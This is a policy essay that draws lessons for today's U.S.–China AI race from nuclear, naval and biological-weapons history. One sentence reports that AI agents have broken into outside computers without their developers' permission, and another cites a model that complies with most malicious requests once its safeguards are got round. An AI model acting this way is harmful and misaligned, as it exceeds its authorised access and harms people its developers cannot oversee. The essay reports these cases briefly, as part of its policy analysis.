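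The case York thought more probable is better for restraint. Without an American test to spur them on and perhaps give them clues, he thought, the Soviets would not have had the weapon until 1957 or 1958. At the midpoints of his ranges, the United States still tests first but has the weapon alone for about one year less, and both countries have it about two years later than they otherwise would. Restraint is then the better choice if *B* is more than half of *G*. York also saw a small chance of a much longer delay, because Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been.

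Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union before becoming its best-known dissident, thought Stalin would have exploited American restraint. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that the Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have kept developing the hydrogen bomb either way. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that nobody had to persuade them to build it. Sakharov believed in the weapon at the time, and described his early position as "practically a mirror image" of that of Edward Teller, the bomb's chief American advocate.

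That is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would have followed a good example. It is much weaker evidence against York's argument, which assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint. It also does not show how Stalin would have responded to a test ban, which would have bound him too without restricting his laboratories. But he could have signed one, let his scientists finish a design, and tested it when they were ready.

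York's two-year delay depends on how much the Soviets learned from Mike. The test spurred them on, and a month later Lavrenti Beria ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish their own device, which he seems to have thought was of the same type. Their device, the Sloika or "layer cake", was actually a single-stage bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. York suggests that fallout from Mike may have given them useful information about Mike's design. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the fallout, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

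The Soviets may not have needed much help. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, show that the Soviets had documented the layered design, called the Sloika, and its solid fuel by 1949, before Truman made his decision. American experts long dismissed the Sloika as a dead end, but Wellerstein and Geist think it was crucial to the later two-stage bomb. An early Soviet sketch of that bomb shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and a Sloika at the other. The Soviets also had reports from Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on a related idea with John von Neumann in 1946. The value of those reports has been disputed since 1952, when Hans Bethe argued that they would have misled the Soviets and Teller disagreed. If the Soviets were close to the two-stage design on their own, York's estimate of two years is probably too long.

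While both sides had only atomic bombs, the American advantage in numbers gave the United States protection that the Soviet Union never had, because the few Soviet bombers that might get through could each destroy only part of a large city. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, a single bomber could destroy the whole city, so the advantage in numbers protected the United States much less.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

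The United States made a similar move in June 1970, when it began to deploy the Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads that could each hit a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). Officials justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In April the Senate had voted 72 to 6 to urge Nixon to seek a mutual halt to such deployments.

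That spring each side proposed a ban that the other was sure to refuse. The American version prohibited flight tests, which the United States had largely finished and the Soviet Union had not begun, and required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet version allowed tests but prohibited production and deployment, so the Soviets could have caught up in the technology, and the Americans could not have checked whether the Soviets were building it.

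The first arms-limitation agreements, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, therefore left MIRVs out. One restricted missile defences so tightly that the original reason for MIRVs largely disappeared. The other froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. Washington could accept those numbers because its missiles carried more warheads.

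This advantage lasted only until the Soviets deployed their own MIRVs in the middle of the decade. Their missiles were larger, so each could carry more warheads. The biggest, which NATO called the SS-18, could lift about seven times as much as a Minuteman III and carried up to ten warheads. By the early 1980s, some 300 of them held about 3,000 warheads, or three for every Minuteman silo.

MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose that a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up one missile to destroy 0.8 of the enemy's, so attacking leaves it relatively weaker. A missile with ten warheads can send two to each of five silos and destroy

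5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 4.8.

American officials spent years looking for ways to protect their silos. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had handled the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

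Kissinger's regret does not prove that a ban was possible. The Soviets had been testing a cruder missile with three warheads since 1968, and they would probably have wanted to test the more advanced kind before giving it up. American submarines remained safe from attack, so a Soviet first strike would still have been suicidal. But Washington could have foreseen that an invention that multiplied the value of each missile would eventually most benefit the country with the largest missiles.

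### HMS Dreadnought

When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the new ship reduced the value of older battleships, of which Britain had the most, roughly twice as many as Germany. *Dreadnought* carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its turbines made it about three knots faster, so the older ships could no longer fight in the front rank. Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that the whole British fleet had been "morally scrapped and labelled obsolete".

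Admiral Sir John Fisher, who championed *Dreadnought*, had a good argument for building it. An Italian designer had published a plan for such a ship in 1903, and Japan and the United States were already working on their own. If the older fleet would lose its value anyway, Britain was better off replacing it first. British yards could also build faster than anyone else's, and they had *Dreadnought* ready for trials a year after laying the keel. Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its new battleships could pass between the North Sea and the Baltic, and did not finish until the summer of 1914.

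By then Britain had about three modern battleships for every two German ones. Its lead was smaller than before and had been expensive to keep, with eight large warships ordered in 1909 alone. *Dreadnought* was only part of the reason the lead shrank, because Germany had been expanding its navy since 1898. But the ship made the competition more winnable for Germany, which from 1906 had to match only Britain's new ships instead of its whole fleet.

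### The case for a longer lead in AI

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a long lead in AI partly for safety. He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that systems could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within about a year. If the United States were two years ahead of China at that point, he thinks it could give up some months of its lead to stop and check whether it still controlled its systems, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He also wants AI companies to guard their secrets far more closely, since China could erase the lead by stealing them.

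Aschenbrenner's argument differs from Strauss's. Strauss wanted the United States to have the Super first because he feared what the Soviet Union would do with it, and nobody suggested using the time to make the Super safe. In Aschenbrenner's account, the leader builds up a lead so that it can use some of that time to make the technology safe.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case with two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying its models. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have "breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that in such a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. It also thinks talks with China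 on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

To show why it matters who wins, Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for getting round safeguards was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support the claim that American companies are more careful at present, but not that a longer lead would make them more careful still. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants the government to restrict.

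AI research multiplies what a given amount of computing power can do, and the leader has far more computing power than the follower. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In this respect the United States is better placed than it was with MIRVs. The advantage could shrink if progress came to depend more on ideas than on chips. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that this shift began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic replies that companies find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

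Extending a lead usually gives followers something to study, as happened when the United States tested Mike and when OpenAI released o1. Chip controls avoid this problem, because refusing to sell a chip teaches followers nothing about how to train a model. But the controls do give followers a reason to make their own chips, as China is doing, and a follower may see them as an attempt to keep it permanently weak.

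The controls have also had gaps. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, but American law covers the sale of chips and not their remote use, so Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

### The policy of winning

The American government says it aims to win the AI race. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and signed one promising to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which called for fewer regulations and more exports of American AI.

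Exports and export controls can work against each other. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anthropic thinks the sales help those companies catch up.

Officials have shown little interest in using the lead to gain time for safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. When several AI executives urged caution in September 2026, Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading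 executives urge caution*, 2026). Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that the United States has time to be careful, but the government treats care as something it may have to give up to keep the lead.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this approach "win first, tidy up later" and argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three. His main evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one leaderboard fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in 13 months. Such percentages understate the gap, but a lead of seven or eight months is still short, so his conclusion remains plausible.

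His evidence on the burden of rules is weaker. He cites a survey in which 67 per cent of participants in a government pilot said that a voluntary risk framework had streamlined their work, and a study in which financial start-ups raised 15 per cent more money after joining a supervised trial scheme. Neither shows how much a mandatory safety test would delay a frontier model. He is more persuasive on how each country's policy affects the other's. In 2023 China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept strict controls on content. He cites scholars who think it dropped the requirement partly to keep its companies competitive. If both governments loosen their rules to gain on each other, they may end up with more dangerous systems and the same gap as before.

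These objections apply mainly to gaining a lead by dropping safety rules. A government could keep the rules and extend its lead by controlling chips, as Anthropic proposes, so critics of that approach also have to explain why the lead itself is worth less than it seems.

### What the lead is for

Arbel and Tokson answer that no single model would end the competition in AI the way the moon landing ended the space race. In their view, the leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think officials who talk of winning should say whether they mean one of these. They accept that a lead in AI is worth having, but no more so than a lead in any other important industry, and they want governments to weigh its benefits against its risks in the usual way.

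They recognise one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that no follower can catch up. They doubt that progress would keep accelerating, because each further gain has so far needed a larger increase in computing power. If they are wrong, the lead would be worth far more, but the leader would be relying on systems nobody yet knows how to control.

Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line but still wants a commanding lead. It expects such a lead to deter aggression, help defenders secure their computers, and give the United States leverage over China on trade and AI governance. The value for cyber defence is the easiest to see. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. With a year's lead,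 defenders would have that long to find such flaws before a rival's model could exploit them.

The claim that a lead would give the United States leverage over China is more doubtful. America's temporary advantage in atomic weapons made Stalin less willing to compromise, and China would have the same reason to wait if it expected to catch up in a year or two. If it did not expect to catch up, it might be more willing to bargain, but it would also have more reason to fear what the United States would do next.

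A longer lead would help safety only if someone used the extra time for it. A 24-month lead over China would still leave several American companies within months of one another, so a company that paused to test its model could fall behind an American competitor. The government could prevent this by making them all pause, but it has promised not to slow them down.

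## Offering to share or renounce the lead

Two rivals may both prefer an agreement to an arms race and still fail to reach one, because neither wants to go first. The leader wants to inspect the follower's laboratories and plants before it gives anything up, since a follower that kept building in secret would otherwise end up ahead. The follower wants equality before it admits inspectors, since inspections would expose its programme to a rival that still has all the weapons. In 1946 the United States took the leader's position and the Soviet Union took the follower's.

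### The problem of going first

The Soviet Union faced a concrete risk, because inspectors touring the country would have found the targets that American bombers lacked. The American risk was that a closed country could sign a treaty and keep building bombs while the United States dismantled its own.

Taking turns making small concessions can solve part of this problem. Suppose that each side loses 60 units by making all its concessions, gains 72 from the other side's, and gains another 20 if the agreement is completed. If one side makes all its concessions first, the other already has its 72 and would be giving up 60 to gain only 20, so it makes none. The first side foresees this and never starts. If each side instead divides its concessions into four equal steps and they alternate, the last step is worth taking because it means giving up 15 to gain the 20 for completion. Each earlier step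 is also worth taking, because the side giving up 15 gains 18 from the other's next step.

Atomic concessions were hard to divide like this. The United States had so few bombs in 1946 that even a small step in disarmament would have been a large share of the arsenal. Some concessions were also irreversible. A map of Soviet plants would be just as useful to a bomber crew if the talks collapsed, whereas American engineers would still know how to make bombs after dismantling the ones they had.

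An offer to share or renounce a lead requires the least sacrifice before the lead exists. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, almost a year before the first atomic test, about a post-war arms race. He wanted them to tell the Soviets about the project before the bomb was built. In September the two leaders decided to keep the secret and to have Bohr watched.

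In their declaration of November 1945, Truman, Attlee and King proposed that the United Nations commission work in stages, each building confidence for the next, but they did not settle what each stage would include. When Byrnes went to Moscow that December to win Soviet support for the commission, Senator Arthur Vandenberg protested to Truman that safeguards had to come before any disclosure. Any treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so the order of the steps mattered in domestic politics as well as in diplomacy.

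### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Lilienthal chaired the advisers who wrote the American plan in early 1946, but J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The advisers first rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors. A power reactor also produces plutonium, so if each country ran its own, inspectors would have to track all the material and guess what each government meant to do with it.

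Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors or using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Violations would be much easier to recognise, because a national uranium enrichment plant, for example, would be illegal whatever its owner said it was for.

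The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized those on its own territory would alert everyone else before it had any bombs, and its rivals would have plants nearby to seize in response. The plan therefore relied on early warning and a rough balance, and it contained little about punishment. It also relied on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs. This proved much less effective than the advisers had hoped.

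Even this plan favoured the United States in the order of its steps. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, which meant sending foreign geologists across the Soviet Union. The United States, meanwhile, would hand over its knowledge gradually. Acheson's committee explained in its covering letter that the country could keep making bombs after the authority began work, but would have to stop at a later stage, which the committee left to negotiation.

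### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, partly because senators trusted him. Baruch kept the plan's international authority but insisted on swift and certain punishment for violators. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a decision to punish it, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

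Acheson thought the changes were a mistake because punishing a great power would mean going to war with it, and the other powers would decide whether to do that regardless of any voting rule. He later wrote that the changes added nothing to a treaty and were almost certain to prevent the Soviets from accepting one. He was probably right that they added little. Most UN members in 1946 were friendly to the United States, so Stalin could easily have seen the loss of the veto as advance permission for an American-led war.

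Gromyko's counter-proposal kept the veto and reversed the order, putting disarmament before international controls. Governments would sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Within six months each would pass laws to punish violators on its own territory. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to trust Soviet courts to punish any secret programme run by the Soviet government.

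American actions during the talks made the offer harder to believe. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. On 1 August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when three of the governments that supported him were due to leave the commission. He won it on 30 December, but the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council. The Soviet Union could block the plan there, and the plan would have limited its veto. Five days before the vote, Igor Kurchatov's team in Moscow had started the first Soviet reactor.

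The two sides moved closer afterwards. In June 1947 the Soviets proposed an international commission that would regularly inspect declared mines and plants, and in 1948 they suggested that the ban and the controls could take effect at the same time, which answered the objection about who should go first. But the Soviets still rejected international ownership, and Western governments thought inspectors would have too little freedom to look for undeclared plants.

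### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. His crash programme had been running for almost ten months when Baruch spoke, and he kept foreigners away from much less sensitive places than uranium mines. He made his offers of 1947 and 1948 while this programme was advancing, and neither would have let outsiders search freely for a hidden programme. This explanation can't be tested, because the United States never offered to stop making bombs first, even for a trial period.

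The American offer also preserved American advantage. The United States would have had bombs until the final stage, and even afterwards its engineers would have had experience that nobody else could match. A Soviet Union that accepted the plan would have given up its chance to gain that experience. Stalin therefore had little reason to accept, and so would a much less suspicious ruler. But a fairer offer might also have failed. To be fair enough for Stalin, it would have had to let him learn to make bombs or leave his country largely closed, and the Senate would hardly have ratified either concession.

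Both governments also used the talks for propaganda. Baruch's vote put the Soviet Union on record as the country that would not support control, while the Soviet demand for an immediate ban appealed to peace movements around the world. Still, the two governments were not necessarily both insincere from the start. Oppenheimer and Acheson had worked hard on a plan they hoped the Soviets might accept, and using the talks for propaganda was easier once agreement seemed unlikely.

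Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough on its own. They point to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, conflicting interests around the world, and very different expectations of what an agreement should do. They find that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946. They work mostly from published histories, which cover the Soviet side thinly, so their account of American motives is better supported than their account of Stalin's.

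They also find that people supported international control for different reasons, and that support from those who thought mainly in terms of national power may have been essential. Baruch's firmness helped make the plan acceptable in Washington, but it also made the plan look like a trap to Moscow.

### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He said the United States would destroy its stocks of germs and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

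Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan reconstruct the decision in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). Nixon's advisers thought the country would lose little by giving up biological weapons because it had thousands of nuclear weapons to answer a germ attack with. Biological weapons also act slowly and depend on the weather, and an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own troops. Nixon gained politically too. He was facing criticism over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and he kept both while giving up weapons the armed forces had little wish to use.

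Secret trials in the Pacific during the 1960s suggested that biological weapons could be useful, since aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Henry Kissinger, thought this was a reason to stop developing them. Germ weapons would be far cheaper than nuclear ones, so if the United States perfected them, it would show poorer countries how to kill on a scale that only nuclear powers could then manage. A leading country with other strong weapons could be safer if nobody had biological ones.

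The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969, and the United States could now support it. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this condition in March 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and prohibited countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had accepted for biological weapons an arrangement that Baruch had called unacceptable for atomic bombs.

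The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how the effort grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not settle the matter until the 1990s, after the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had described the programme to British intelligence and Boris Yeltsin had admitted it existed.

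The Soviets may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States was hiding a programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. American intelligence may have encouraged this suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that it had used double agents to feed the Soviets false hints of a continuing American programme. If so, one part of the government was undermining the example that another part was trying to set. Inspections would have caught Soviet cheating and could also have shown the Soviets that the Americans had stopped.

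So a leader that renounces a weapon without any way to verify compliance should not count on its rival to do the same, even if the rival signs an agreement. Nixon's decision was still defensible without verification. The United States lost little when the Soviets cheated, because its nuclear weapons continued to deter an attack. Truman would have had nothing comparable to hold back the Soviet army if he had given up the atomic bomb in 1946.

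The episode is weak evidence that restraint provokes a rival to arm. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and Soviet biologists had their own reasons for expanding it in the early 1970s, including new techniques for altering genes. The American withdrawal may have made a Soviet lead look attainable, but Soviet leaders might have approved the expansion anyway. The treaty still had some value even though one large member cheated, because it gave other governments a rule to cite. Most countries have never built such weapons, though many probably would not have wanted them anyway.

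### Proposals for joint control of AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, write that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan because it believed the plan would cement American dominance. They argue that a proposal to lock in one country's technological advantage cannot be expected to look fair to its rivals. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their view became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

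The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates the point about fairness because it also froze an advantage. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them, yet most of the world joined. Many of those countries did not want a bomb, and the treaty promised them help with nuclear power. The countries that most wanted to catch up did not join so readily. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined only in 1992, when it already had an arsenal it could keep. An unequal agreement can therefore attract countries that are not competing for the lead, but the leader's main rival is likely to hold out until it has caught up.

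Some proposals for AI copy the Acheson–Lilienthal plan directly. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that international control would require governments to give up a great deal of sovereignty, but think new technologies may require a sacrifice on that scale. An international authority would need to control something scarce, as uranium seemed to be in 1946, and advanced chips are the best candidate. But handing over chips would mean a much greater economic loss than handing over reactors would have then. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology, while the commercial value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s.

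Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme but is less demanding. Member countries would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that did not join. The scheme would give China a reason to accept limits if it joined, and would otherwise look much like the present American chip controls with more countries enforcing them.

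A leader can also limit what it shares to safety knowledge. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety assistance, which Hatz summarises, finds that this is harder when the technology is complex, because engineers have to work together closely and each side risks exposing sensitive details of its own systems. A leader can publish general principles, but to help with a particular safeguard it may have to let a rival see how the system works.

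Others want to build the tools for checking an agreement before anyone negotiates one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the American government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, with shared test equipment, prize competitions and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. Ideally, a country could use such a centre to prove that its chips were not doing prohibited training, without showing inspectors its models or code. That would make being inspected first much less dangerous, which nobody could do for inspections of Soviet uranium mines. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's help. If they succeeded, an agreement could begin before either side admitted inspectors.

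In the same document, IFP recommends extending the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to give the United States more time and leverage. It also recommends using official talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The two aims are compatible if China believes the United States will eventually trade the leverage away. Otherwise, China has a reason to refuse, as Boudreaux and colleagues describe.

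### The American–Chinese dialogue on AI

The United States and China held the first in a series of official talks on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China calls them an AI dialogue.

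The channel addresses a problem that the two sides can solve without giving up any capability. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have already broken into outside computers without their developers' permission. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the governments have defined an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

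The Chinese side seems to want more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the November agenda include a common scale for grading risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of the speech, notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

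Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

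Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the promise is being kept, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be very hard, because an outsider watching an attack can't tell whether an officer studied the machine's recommendation before approving it. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Both governments may keep the promise anyway, since each has its own reasons to keep a computer from starting a war. But those reasons weaken once a war is under way, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

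The governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Their armed forces have also been talking more often, including at a two-day meeting on crisis communications in early November. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

The United States has meanwhile continued to protect its lead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* that on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using such rules to suppress Chinese AI.

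Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, told Agence France-Presse that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A leader can discuss hotlines and testing methods without giving up its advantage. A treaty limiting the most capable systems would probably require the United States to offer something China wants, most obviously access to the chips that Washington has just made harder to get.

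## Keeping the lead while promising not to abuse it

A leader that will not give up its advantage can still promise not to dominate anyone with it. It has a selfish reason to promise this, because a frightened follower may act first. In 1945 the Soviet Union could not destroy the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made material for American atomic bombs. But a follower in AI might be able to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before they produced anything decisive.

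The commitment problem that tempted some Americans to attack the Soviet Union can also tempt a follower to attack the leader, if the follower thinks that no promise the leader makes today will restrain it later.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will not let a rival win a monopoly on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state that won such a monopoly would have its rivals at its mercy, and that a state that lost control of its project would endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to disable any such project before it is finished. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the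 other even after suffering a first strike.

They expect a rival to begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. They doubt that a leader could protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

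Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists but must be managed carefully to prevent war. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want enough inspection for a rival to distinguish between a bid for dominance and a service that answers customers' questions.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which is easy to detect, whereas here a government would be threatening to respond to a research programme. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that there is no obvious moment when such a programme becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that intelligence about it would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before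 anyone struck could also block the strike. He expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia.

### Why a bid for dominance may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume for the sake of argument, as advocates of a race believe, that superintelligence will bring military dominance and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival would then see the leader's project as a threat to its survival and might attack.

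The leader could avoid that danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and people involved. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner proposes spending part of a two-year lead on safety, but a lead that long may also make China desperate.

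Better security could stop China from stealing the leader's work and erasing the lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the winner did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

They conclude that both sides would be better off holding back, and that each would do so if it trusted the other. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth

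2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

A state should hold back if *q* is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

But the threshold is low only because Katzke and Futerman give a state that holds back alone a payoff hardly worse than that of one that races alongside its rival. By their own assumptions, the state that holds back alone would be at the mercy of a rival with a decisive advantage. If that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, a state should hold back only if it is about 93 per cent sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is nearly as bad, since it may end in war. If both racing is worth −90, the threshold drops to about 56 per cent, but inspectors would still find it hard to provide that much confidence.

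### Why estimates of the danger differ

Researchers at RAND put the risk of war lower. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. On that view, the follower has more reason to fear an attack than the leader does, as in 1945.

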